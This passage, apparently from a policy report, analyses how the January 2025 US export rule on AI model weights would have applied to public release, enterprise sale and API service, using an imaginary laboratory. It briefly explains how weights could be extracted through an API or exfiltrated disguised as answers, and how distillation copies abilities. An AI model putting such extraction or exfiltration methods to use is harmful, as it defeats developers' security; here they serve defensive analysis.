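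Most transfers to favoured companies would not have needed an application, because BIS created a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It was the only exception available for controlled weights. As set out in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, which still carried the text in August 2026, it requires that the recipient:

- has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or another listed place;
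- is located outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China;
- stores the weights in a facility that meets specified security standards.

A company's nationality therefore mattered more than its location.

| Recipient of controlled weights | Treatment |
|---|---|
| German bank, in Frankfurt | Exception, if storage is secure |
| German bank's branch in Singapore | Exception, if storage is secure |
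| American cloud company's data centre in Brazil | Exception, if storage is secure |
| Singaporean bank's branch in London | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Polish hospital, in Warsaw | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| German bank's branch in Shanghai | Licence; the text conflicts on how BIS would review it |

The Shanghai case is unclear because the explanation sets a presumption of denial for any destination not on the list, while under the regulation only the location of the recipient's headquarters matters.

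The facility storing the weights had to meet the US government's strictest security level for cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. It needed a windowless server area, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used.

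BIS also required any connection through which the whole weight file could leak in six months or less to be a narrow API, secured against attempts to extract the model. For a two-terabyte file, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

These standards were conditions for storing weights abroad, so the rule did not impose them on a laboratory that kept its weights only in the United States. This is an odd gap, since BIS worried about theft as well as sales, and a licence requirement does not stop a thief from copying weights from an American server.

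The rule did not restrict API access. BIS said that controlling the location of the weights would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models through applications and APIs.

### Foreign employees of AI laboratories

Combined with the deemed export rule, a worldwide licence requirement could have meant that a laboratory needed a licence for a British engineer as well as a Chinese one.

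BIS avoided this by exempting the "permanent regular employees" of companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or another listed place. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore work with controlled weights without a licence under the worldwide requirement. The exemption did not lift the separate anti-terrorism control, so an Iranian colleague may still have needed a licence. An Indian company's research office in San Francisco could not use the exemption, so its Indian engineers would have needed licences to receive controlled weights, with a presumption of denial.

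The exemption let American laboratories keep their foreign staff but weakened security somewhat. BIS considered a single leak so dangerous that it presumed it would deny a license to export weights to a hospital in Warsaw, yet it exempted thousands of foreign employees who might have direct access to them. The exemption was probably the right choice, because immigrants do so much of the work at American technology companies that strict licensing would have slowed the laboratories down.

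### Models trained abroad on American chips

A control on American weights alone would not have stopped a foreign company from buying advanced chips and training a model itself, so BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule treated a foreign data centre as a factory, its advanced chips and servers as major components, and the weights as its product. If the chips or servers were subject to the EAR and matched certain entries on the control list, closed weights trained on them with 10^26 or more operations were also subject to the EAR.

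ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a client summary, introduced this part of the rule with "And why not have yet another one?"

A laboratory in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model on controlled American chips with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would need a licence from BIS to sell the weights to a bank in Kenya. BIS would presume denial, even if no American had worked on the model and the weights had never been in the United States. The laboratory could send the weights to a bank in Germany under the AIA exception if the bank's storage met the standards. The rule would still apply if the laboratory fine-tuned the model on other chips or quantized it, but not if it published the weights.

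The rule gave BIS authority over many transfers that it had little chance of detecting. Shipping chips leaves customs records and invoices, but a file sent from one foreign company to another might never pass through the United States. Companies with American business to lose might well have complied, but a Chinese laboratory already under sanctions had less reason to.

BIS also addressed foreign-owned companies that trained models inside the United States. Suppose the American subsidiary of a Brazilian company rents chips from an American cloud provider and uses them to train a model above the threshold. Giving the subsidiary the finished weights within the United States is not an export, but BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send them to its parent. BIS told providers to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for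 any licence required or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did neither might be liable for helping the customer break the rules.

The chip part of the rule also used the threshold. BIS offered approved data-centre operators a simpler way to obtain large numbers of chips abroad. In return, they could not train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the listed places without permission, or rent out computing power for that purpose to companies based elsewhere. They could fine-tune such a model using up to a quarter as many operations as its original training took, and could run it to answer customers' queries.

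### Computing power as a measure of danger

BIS acknowledged that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. It cited research showing that performance improves as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing used in training. But it said this relationship holds for a fixed architecture, and architectures and training methods keep changing. BIS also said that closed developers were getting more ability from the same computing, which suggests that the threshold would miss a growing number of capable models.

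The count also leaves out computing done after training. Some models reason at length before they answer and can solve harder problems when given more time. Two models with the same training count can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user with enough chips.

The proxy is a particularly poor measure of biological risk. To illustrate the danger, BIS described a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts design and make weapons. Such a model could be far smaller than a leading chatbot. Because BIS had dropped the lower threshold for biological models, a company could export one trained with 10^25 operations without a licence under ECCN 4E091.

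Training compute has advantages as a proxy for dangerous abilities. Developers set a computing budget before training, so they can tell early whether the control will apply. Two engineers counting the same operations should get similar numbers, while tests of dangerous abilities come later and experts may disagree about the results. BIS also said it would consider better measures as they became available. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models officials should examine, but weaker reasons to presume denial for a model that nobody has tested.

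### The incentive to publish

Because the control excluded open weights, a developer could avoid it by publishing its model's weights. An American company that wanted to supply a closed model above the threshold to one carefully chosen partner in Poland would need a licence, and BIS would presume denial. If the company posted the same weights on a public website, it would need no licence, and anyone could download them, including the Chinese military.

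Few leading developers would have made that choice. Their weights are worth a great deal because competitors do not have them, and the developers could still sell access through an API. BIS observed that developers closely held the most advanced closed weights. The incentive would have been stronger for a company that earned little from its model directly, or whose business was selling private copies to customers in countries not on the list.

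Publishing a sufficiently strong open model could also have helped a developer's competitors by raising the threshold for everyone, since their closed weights might then be free to export. BIS's main safeguard was that it could reconsider the exclusion if open models became more dangerous, but the models that prompted it to do so would already be public.

### The burden on allies

The favoured list included 10 of the European Union's 27 members. It omitted Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, as well as Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. For model weights, BIS applied the same presumption of denial to companies from these countries as to companies from China. For chips, however, it would presume approval for countries in Poland's position until they reached a quota.

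BIS could answer in part that customers in those countries could still use the models. An American cloud company could install controlled weights in a secure data centre in Warsaw under the AIA exception and serve a Polish hospital from there. The hospital would have found it very hard to get its own copy of the weights.

Allies on the list would have had obligations too. A French laboratory that trained a large closed model on American chips in Paris would have had to meet American security standards before copying its own weights to its data centre in Frankfurt. BIS argued that a model trained abroad is as dangerous as one trained in the United States, which is true but does not explain why France could not be trusted to protect a French model. The rule also gave foreign developers a reason to look for chips outside American control. Few good alternatives existed in January 2025, but such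 a restriction can help a competitor, as one did with the Chinese processors in the Sunway supercomputer.

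## What a weight control requires for public release, enterprise sale and API service

Suppose BIS had enforced the January 2025 rule. Larkfield, an imaginary laboratory in California, has trained a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text. Training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and no published model is as capable, so the unpublished weights fall under ECCN 4E091. Larkfield can publish the two-terabyte file of weights, sell copies to companies, or keep the file and sell access to the model through an API. BIS deleted the entry in November 2026, but a new control on weights would raise most of the same questions.

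### Public release

If Larkfield puts the file on a public website and lets anyone download and share it, the weights count as published and Larkfield needs no licence. BIS (2025) says in its security guidelines for data centres that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

Many releases that companies call open are only partly open. The law firm WilmerHale, in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, expected the published exclusion to cover many open-weight models, "depending on the terms of their license". Section 734.7, which defines "published", gives no examples involving model licences, so Larkfield's lawyers would have to work from the definition itself, which requires that the public can get the file and that recipients are free to share it.

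Gating a download can affect whether the weights count as published. If Larkfield asks visitors for a name and email address but its website approves everyone automatically, the weights are probably still published, because material available by subscription to anyone who wants one counts as published under the regulation. If staff read the applications and reject some, only people Larkfield has chosen can get the file, and the weights stay controlled. Blocking visitors from China is harder to judge. It excludes a large part of the world's public, but material in a public library also counts as published, even though most foreigners cannot visit the library.

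A ban on sharing clearly affects whether a release counts as published, but a ban on military use should not, because it does not stop a recipient from giving the weights to someone else. Many model licences fall in between, because they allow sharing only if the recipient passes on the same terms. Such a release is probably published, since anyone can meet that condition and BIS does not treat copyright as a restriction on dissemination. Meta's Llama licences went further and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. That affects very few companies, but a strict reader could still call it a restriction.

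A laboratory can make its legal position worse by restricting, as a precaution, who may receive its weights. If Larkfield forbids recipients to pass the weights to anyone in Iran or to the Chinese military, it has restricted further dissemination, and the weights are arguably still subject to the EAR. In that case, Larkfield would have exported controlled weights to every country where someone downloaded them.

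A staged release may not count as publication until its last stage. Larkfield might send the weights to 20 outside testers in March and to several hundred universities in June, then publish them in September. Until September the weights are unpublished, and each copy sent abroad needs a licence or an exception. An intention to publish later helps only in a narrow case. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from an American physics laboratory, quotes the part of the definition on submitted work, which covers a "computer-readable dataset" as well as a manuscript. A weight file might count as a dataset, but the provision is meant for authors who send work to co-authors, editors or conference organisers and will make it public if it is accepted. Testers have a different role, because their findings may lead Larkfield to cancel the release.

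This complicates safety testing before release. A Singaporean university would need a licence to examine the weights in March, when its findings could still stop the release, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial. It could download them freely in September, after the release. A British institute could use Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the licence exception for organisations based in the United States and 18 favoured places, if its storage met BIS's standards.

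Larkfield should keep a dated copy of the download page and the licence, because it may have to prove years later that the weights were published. Taking the file down would probably not bring the published version back under export control, because the public has already had access to it. A later version with further private training is a different set of weights and needs its own classification.

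### What a rule on open weights would have to change

To control published weights, BIS would first have to remove the exclusion for them from ECCN 4E091 and add an exception to section 734.7, as it did for encryption and firearm files.

A control on weights would have to specify who makes the export when a model is released publicly. If Larkfield uploads the file to a server in Ohio and a student in Jakarta downloads it, Larkfield could argue that the student caused the transmission abroad. BIS concluded in a 2009 letter on cloud computing that a customer abroad cannot be the exporter, so there might be no exporter. The encryption rules of the 1990s dealt with this by treating the posting as an export unless the person posting took precautions against foreign downloads. A rule on weights would need similar wording. It would also have to define the duties of websites that host models, and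 of people who repost a file or publish a modified version.

The larger difficulty is timing, because after an unlicensed release of weights BIS can punish the publisher but cannot affect the copies. The first downloads of Larkfield's file could finish within hours, and everyone who had downloaded it could then supply others. When a company ships machine tools without a licence, by contrast, BIS can stop later shipments of parts, and the buyer may lose the use of the machines.

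BIS would therefore have to apply an open-weight control entirely before release. The encryption notice introduced in 2000 is a poor model because the publisher can post the code as soon as it has emailed the notice. BIS would need a waiting period, access to the model for testing, and the power to refuse permission. Such a scheme is much closer to the licensing that the *Bernstein* panel rejected, so it would probably need the safeguards that the panel found lacking.

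The rule would also have to deal with foreign developers. If it covered only American releases, users could turn to a Chinese or French model of similar ability. But if BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to open weights, a Paris laboratory that had trained on American chips would need American permission to publish its model, which France would be unlikely to accept.

### Selling a copy to a company

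A shipping company in Copenhagen wants to run Larkfield's model on its own servers so that its customers' data stays on site. Sending the company the model weights is an export to Denmark.

Larkfield first has to classify both the weights and the software it delivers to load and run them. The weights are in ECCN 4E091, but WilmerHale points out that this entry does not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. Larkfield has to classify those parts separately, and a component that encrypts data may fall under the encryption entries. If Larkfield fine-tunes the model on shipping documents before delivery, it adds those operations to the model's training count.

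Larkfield next checks the customer, its directors and the site against the Entity List and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists. It then traces who ultimately owns the customer, because the AIA exception depends on where the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is.

| Who owns the Copenhagen company | Result |
|---|---|
| Danish shareholders, with no parent company | AIA exception, if storage is secure |
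| A Japanese group | AIA exception, if storage is secure |
| A Singaporean group | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Danish and Singaporean groups, half each | Doubtful; Larkfield should ask BIS |

The company's registration papers may not be enough to answer the question, because a Danish firm may belong to an investment fund registered in one country and run from another. Larkfield needs a signed statement of ownership and an independent check against a company register, commercial database or similar source. BIS used ownership as a test again in November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) told data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.

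Besides checking ownership, Larkfield must check the recipient's location and have no reason to suspect a forbidden use, such as work on missiles. If the recipient qualifies for the exception, Larkfield can send the file without applying to BIS. If not, Larkfield has to apply and explain why BIS should approve the licence despite its presumption of denial. A licence would generally last four years, compared with one year for advanced chips. Most customers would probably lose interest in a frontier model before its licence expired.

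### Security conditions on the customer's servers

The AIA exception requires the weights to be stored in a facility that meets the requirements in three paragraphs of BIS's data-centre guidelines, on general security, AI-specific security and personnel. WilmerHale describes these as additional conditions for recipients outside the favoured places, which would exempt a server room in Copenhagen. The regulation supports a stricter reading, because it makes all controlled weights "subject to the additional requirements". Larkfield would be wise to follow the stricter reading.

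The firm also writes that exporters of weights have to meet certification and reporting requirements, but the regulation applies those requirements to chips and related items rather than weights. Larkfield should probably collect a written certificate from its customer anyway, to help show that it had asked the right questions.

The conditions would be hard for an ordinary company to meet. On top of physical protection and a yearly outside assessment, BIS requires the facility to:

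- rate the weights "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability;
- use software and hardware that detect tampering;
- log how people use the model, including through outside APIs and fine-tuning tools;
- review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, and limit its output to what its legitimate purpose needs;
- run a programme to detect employees who might steal the weights or help someone else do so.

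It must also do closer vetting of anyone who has worked for a China-based company before giving them unescorted access. Most shipping companies do not run a server room like this. The realistic choice would be a cloud company's certified data centre, which would partly defeat the purpose of keeping everything in the building.

The ban on keeping weights on machines that other organisations use, or that hold their data, is ambiguous for shared services. The Danish company can meet this condition easily because it is the only user. A cloud company that serves the model to 500 clients has to briefly hold their queries and the weights in the same chips' memory, which the condition might forbid if read literally. BIS probably meant only the machines that store the weights file, since it expected providers to serve these models through APIs.

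### Limits on onward transfer, audits and records

Export law still applies to the file after delivery, so the Danish company needs a further licence or exception to copy it to an office in Rotterdam or give it to a Danish supplier. Larkfield's contract should name the permitted site and the number of copies, and require Larkfield's consent before anyone moves the file. The same limits on sharing would stop a public release from counting as published.

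The contract should also cover a takeover. If a Singaporean group buys the Danish company, the weights stay on the same servers, but their holder no longer qualifies for the AIA exception. The rule does not specify whether a takeover counts as a transfer. Larkfield can avoid the question by requiring notice of any sale of the company and keeping the right to withdraw the weights before the deal closes.

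A contract can require a customer to give up the weights, but this is harder to enforce. The customer can sign a statement that it has deleted the file, but Larkfield cannot check for copies on unlisted drives. To reduce this risk, Larkfield can encrypt the weights so that they can be decrypted only inside approved chips, which hide them even from the machine's operator, and it can require a new key each month. A skilled attacker with physical possession of the hardware may still get past these protections, so Larkfield still needs to choose its customers carefully.

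Larkfield would want the right to inspect the site, read the access logs and receive the assessor's yearly report. BIS added the AIA exception to the transactions for which exporters must keep records, usually for five years under the EAR. For the Copenhagen sale, Larkfield's records would include the classification, the ownership evidence, the list check results, the assessor's report, the contract, and a log of when it sent the weights and to which machine.

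### Weights in a foreign cloud region

Larkfield also wants to serve customers in Brazil from data centres in São Paulo. It can rent machines there and run the model itself, or give a copy to a cloud company that sells access. The weights leave the United States either way, but in the second case the cloud company holds them.

If Larkfield rents from an American cloud company, or gives it a copy of the weights, the AIA exception applies because the holder has its headquarters in the United States, provided the data centre meets the security standards. If Larkfield gives a copy to a Brazilian cloud company, Larkfield needs a licence and BIS would presume denial. Brazilian customers could send the same queries and get the same answers either way. The rule would have favoured American cloud companies over local ones, which is hard to justify where a local company has equally good security.

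Larkfield also has to know where the cloud company's systems automatically copy data, because cloud services often keep a backup in a second region in case the first one fails. Copying a backup from São Paulo to Singapore is a reexport unless it qualifies for the section 734.18 exception for end-to-end encrypted files. The contract should list the permitted regions, and the technical settings should block copying to any others.

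### Cloud firms that train models for foreign-owned customers

BIS's "know your customer" guidance lists red flags, facts that should make an exporter ask more questions before going ahead. The January 2025 rule added red flag 28 for companies that rent out computing power. It applies when a company's computing services help train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the favoured places.

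Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes the guidance as meant for providers in the United States whose customer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. BIS was mainly worried about that arrangement, but the guidance does not mention subsidiaries or the location of the computers, and it extends to "other computing products or services". It could therefore cover a consultant who manages a training run for an Indian company.

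If the Californian subsidiary of an Indian company asks a cloud provider for 30,000 chips, the provider cannot see what the customer is training, but it can estimate the scale. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that, the cluster does 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 96 days. The provider should therefore question a four-month rental but need not question a two-week one. The customer could hide the total by splitting the work between providers, since none of them would see all of it.

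The provider then asks whether the customer plans to export the finished model, which may need a licence. If the customer says no, the guidance requires no further step, although a provider with good reason to doubt the answer could not safely ignore that doubt. A customer may also answer honestly and change its plans later.

The guidance worried lawyers mainly because of the liability it could create. BIS wrote that if the customer exports the weights without a required licence, the provider "will have aided and abetted" the violation. WilmerHale took this to mean that BIS thinks it can hold providers liable under a provision that does not require proof of fault, and expected providers to need stricter compliance commitments. Liability without fault would be harsh on a provider that had asked the customer and received a false answer. The provider's best protection is a written record of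 the question and answer, and a contract that forbids unlicensed exports and lets it end the service.

Providers that accepted BIS's simplified route for importing chips would have had a stronger duty, because they would have needed permission to train controlled models for companies based outside the favoured places. Read literally, that condition also covered their data centres in the United States. Such a provider would have had to get permission or refuse the Indian company's subsidiary, while a competitor outside the scheme would only have had to ask about exports.

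### Answering queries from abroad

Now suppose Larkfield keeps the weights in Virginia, and an accountant in Nairobi asks the model to summarise a contract. The accountant's text goes to Virginia, and a 500-token answer comes back. That answer is about two kilobytes of text, roughly a billionth of the size of the weight file. The weights stay in Virginia, and the accountant could not rebuild the model from the answer.

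When Larkfield serves its model through an API, it doesn't send the weights out of the United States, which is the first meaning of an export in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, or reveal them to a foreign person. The January 2025 rule followed the same reasoning. A control limited to weights gives Larkfield no reason to screen its API users by nationality. BIS told approved data-centre operators that it would prohibit API access only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

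Some API features, such as fine-tuning the model on a customer's own data, come closer to handing over weights. The customer still receives only answers if the adapted model stays on Larkfield's servers, but Larkfield exports the adapted weights if it lets a customer in Kenya download them. Fine-tuning sometimes leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. It is uncertain whether that file counts as controlled on its own, because ECCN 4E091 covers a model's parameters without setting a minimum number.

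An API can also leak weights if its answers contain too much detail. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used the detailed scores that OpenAI's API returned with its text to recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer is a small fraction of a model, and a developer can limit the scores, but the experiment shows why BIS wanted providers to secure their APIs against extraction.

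Limiting the rate of output is less useful for a popular service, because the limit has to allow for heavy normal traffic. If Larkfield serves 10,000 users at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token, it sends out two megabytes a second. A thief who could disguise weights as answers could send out the whole file at that rate in under 12 days. Larkfield therefore has to make sure that the serving system can send only text, and watch for accounts that receive unusual amounts of it.

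### Copying the model to an overseas server

Larkfield exports the model when it installs a copy in Singapore to serve Asian customers, even though the users still receive only answers. It can use the AIA exception if the data centre meets the security standards, but it must keep records of the copy.

Installing the model abroad may save less time than Larkfield expects. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 0.16 seconds to travel from Virginia to Singapore and back. That delay matters for a voice assistant, but hardly at all for a report that takes a minute to write. Larkfield may have better reasons to install the model abroad, such as a shortage of chips at home or customers in countries whose laws require their data to stay there.

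An engineer at Larkfield may export model weights without noticing, because moving the file to another country is an export just as selling it abroad is. A deployment tool may copy the newest model to every region where the company has servers, including one that no lawyer has reviewed. An employee in Zurich may download a version to test it, and another may fly to a conference abroad with weights on a laptop.

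### Foreign engineers with access to the file

Giving Larkfield's foreign staff in California access to the weights could count as a deemed export, because ECCN 4E091 treats weights as technology. The exemption for permanent regular employees covers a Canadian engineer on a work visa but may not be enough for an Iranian engineer.

The question does not arise if the Iranian engineer is a permanent resident. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that the same is true of people protected by immigration law, including refugees and people with asylum.

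An intern from Brazil probably falls outside the exemption. The EAR defines a permanent regular employee as someone employed for at least a year, though some long-term contractors who work full-time for the company also qualify. A three-month intern would therefore need a licence to receive the weights, as would many visiting academics and short-term contractors.

It is less clear what counts as receiving the weights. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, inspection is a release if it reveals technology to a foreign person. A visitor who sees the weights on a screen learns almost nothing from the numbers. But the definition of a deemed export also includes "otherwise transferring" technology, which describes an engineer who copies the file to a personal drive and never opens it. An engineer who can restart the servers but has no reason to touch the file falls between these cases. BIS does not treat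 unused access as a release, so Larkfield needs logs of who opened or copied the weights.

The simplest solution is to give very few people access to the file. Most engineers can improve and test the model through an internal API, much as a customer would. The intern from Brazil could do useful work this way all summer without receiving any weights.

### The internal programme

Larkfield could not reliably do any of this one transaction at a time, so it needs a standing programme, starting with a log of training compute. For every run, the log should record the chips used, the hours, the measured operations, any model the run started from, and any other model that generated some of the data. It should trigger an alert to the lawyers well before a model reaches 10^26 operations. It should also cover fine-tuning, since a small team adapting a model for a customer could cross the threshold unintentionally.

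The log also helps with partly trained models. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training in case the run fails. Larkfield's model passes 10^26 operations when training is about 83 per cent complete. Checkpoints saved before then are arguably not controlled, although the last of them may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Protecting all checkpoints in the same way would be simpler and safer.

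An inventory should then list each copy of the weights, including checkpoints, backups and compressed versions, with its location, its owner and the legal basis for any copy abroad. A fingerprint of each file, calculated from its contents, lets software search the company's storage for copies missing from the list. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the search finds careless copying more easily than theft.

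To set access controls, Larkfield needs each employee's citizenship and immigration status, because both can affect whether a licence is required. It should keep that information separate from hiring. US law generally forbids employers to reject protected workers because of their citizenship, and the export rules limit what a person may receive without restricting whom a company may employ. The system could also require two people to approve any copying of the weights, which would make theft by one employee harder.

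Encryption protects the weights file in transit and on disk. Larkfield should keep the keys in a different system from the weights, so that one break-in does not expose both. Once the model is running on decrypted weights, Larkfield depends more on restricting the serving software and capping how much data can leave the machines.

The last part is incident reporting. Staff need to know that a copy in the wrong region or a burst of outbound traffic is a legal matter as well as a technical one. Larkfield would have to stop the transfer, preserve the logs, find out who received the weights and decide whether to tell BIS, which generally reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. The January 2025 rule gave approved data-centre operators 30 days to report chips lost, stolen or tampered with in transit, but set no comparable deadline for stolen weights. Thirty days would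 have been far too long anyway, because a thief can copy weights in hours.

### RAND's five security levels

Licences do not prevent theft, so a laboratory's security may matter more than its paperwork. The usual scale for rating that security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (Nevo et al., 2024). The report identifies 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each could probably stop.

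- **SL1** stops amateurs with little money and a few days to spend.
- **SL2** stops professional criminals who try many targets and take what is easy.
- **SL3** stops major criminal groups and malicious insiders.
- **SL4** stops routine operations by leading state hackers, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million for one operation.
- **SL5** stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

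RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces. BIS's storage conditions include similar measures but do not refer to the report's security levels. The conditions would probably stop most criminals, but they would be less likely to stop a state that had made Larkfield's model a priority, particularly if it had recruited an employee.

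In their published commitments, the leading laboratories mostly aimed for the middle of RAND's scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, with more than 100 controls, including limits on the data that could leave the systems holding the model's weights. The standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, so it fell short of SL3 in that respect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone cause mass casualties with biological weapons and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of AI researchers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set its own standard for highly capable models.

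None of these 2025 documents promised SL5. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. These commitments were also voluntary, and the companies mostly judged their own compliance. BIS would have required a yearly outside assessment, which is stricter than self-assessment, but only for copies abroad.

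### The three channels compared

| Channel | Act that triggers the control | Main duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | None, if the weights count as published | Let anyone obtain the file and pass it on | Nobody can recall the file |
| Enterprise sale | Sending the file abroad, or passing it to a new user or use within a foreign country | Check ownership and use, get a licence or qualify for the exception, secure and track each copy | The seller and BIS may never learn of an onward copy |
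| API service | None for a query; copying the weights abroad or releasing them to a foreign engineer | Control where the servers are and who can reach the file | Foreign users can still use the model's abilities |

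## Non-enforcement, distillation and the remote access bill, May 2025 to May 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so no real laboratory ever had to do what the rule's control on closed weights would have required of Larkfield. Over the following year, the government promoted American models abroad and focused its controls on chips. American laboratories complained that Chinese competitors were copying their models' abilities by querying the models, and the House of Representatives voted to let the Commerce Department control remote access.

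### A control that stayed on the books

BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested. Most of these objections concerned the chip quotas and the ranking of countries. BIS did not argue that frontier weights were safe to export, and it promised a replacement rule without saying what would be in it. In *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), WilmerHale said it would watch whether the administration would bring back the control on closed weights or add one on open weights.

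To delete the regulation, BIS had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, not just make an announcement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that no notice had appeared, so the text was unchanged even though enforcement officials had orders to ignore it. BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, after 18 months in which the entry was on the control list but had no practical effect. Later accounts often date the rescission too early. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* states that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, and Rozenshtein writes that President Trump did so immediately on his return to office.

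The entry covered models that already existed. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used more than 4 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. If xAI had sent the unpublished weights to a Polish customer that summer without a licence, it would have broken the regulation as written. The government generally has five years to seek penalties, so a later administration could in theory have brought a case, but it would probably have lost because xAI could have cited BIS's own announcement.

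BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, all about chips:

- A policy statement warned that supplying advanced chips, including to a foreign cloud company, could require a licence if the supplier knew that someone would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another arms-embargoed country. Americans who helped with such training could need a licence too.
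- A list of red flags for smuggling included a bulk buyer whose only address is a home, and a data-centre operator that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips.
- A notice warned companies that they risked penalties for buying or using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of American controls. BIS made an exception for testing a chip to find out what it can do.

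These documents were not regulations, but WilmerHale explains that they can give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. A seller that has been told the signs of smuggling will struggle to claim it did not know. The firm's summary describes one document as a warning about American AI models being used to train Chinese ones, but BIS was warning about American chips. The guidance put no new limit on weights. In practice, a laboratory could again sell a closed model to an unlisted Chinese company if it knew of no prohibited use, as in 2023.

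### From restriction to promotion

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which strongly favoured open weights. It argued that start-ups need models that do not tie them to a closed provider, that many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to one, and that researchers need weights for rigorous experiments. It also said that open models could become global standards in business and research, and the administration wanted those standards to be American. The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights.

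NTIA had made similar points a year earlier, but it had also told the government to be ready to restrict open weights if the evidence changed. The plan proposed no such restriction. It called for a Commerce Department testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for tighter enforcement of the chip controls.

Two weeks later OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI reported that training the larger one took 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip could do 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of that speed, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold in ECCN 4E091. The leading American laboratories still kept their largest models closed, so the government's encouragement had not yet led to the case that worried BIS in January 2025.

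On the day the plan appeared, Trump also signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. The order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers. A package combines chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Packages that the government selects can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but they must still comply with export controls.

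The programme would have been awkward to run alongside an enforced ECCN 4E091. If a package had included a frontier model's weights for an Emirati company, the Commerce Department would have been promoting the sale while BIS, one of its own bureaus, reviewed it under a presumption of denial.

The government could keep the programme and still impose a narrower control, such as requiring licences only for China and other embargoed countries or making secure storage a condition of a package. A control on open weights is much harder to reconcile with the plan, because a model can hardly become a world standard if its developer must ask permission before publishing it.

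### How abilities leave through answers

Both policies assumed that the way to get a model's abilities is to get the model. Distillation makes that only partly true. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The process usually has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions on the skill it wants, such as programming or mathematics.
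2. The teacher answers them, often with its working.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the sums.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers, adjusting its weights to make each successive token of the teacher's answer more probable.

In the last step, the usual measure of error for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the student gave it. If the student gave the teacher's next token a 10 per cent chance, the error is 2.3. If training raises that chance to 90 per cent, the error falls to about 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to produce answers similar to the teacher's, even to questions that were not among them. The student has its own weights, which may be far fewer than the teacher's.

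A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts instead of writing example answers. The student then learns from the grades which of its own attempts to imitate.

DeepSeek (2025) measured the benefit of distillation in *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers found by trial and error. That copy solved 47 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, solved 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek owned R1, so nobody could object to its use, and laboratories commonly make small, cheap versions of their own large models in this way.

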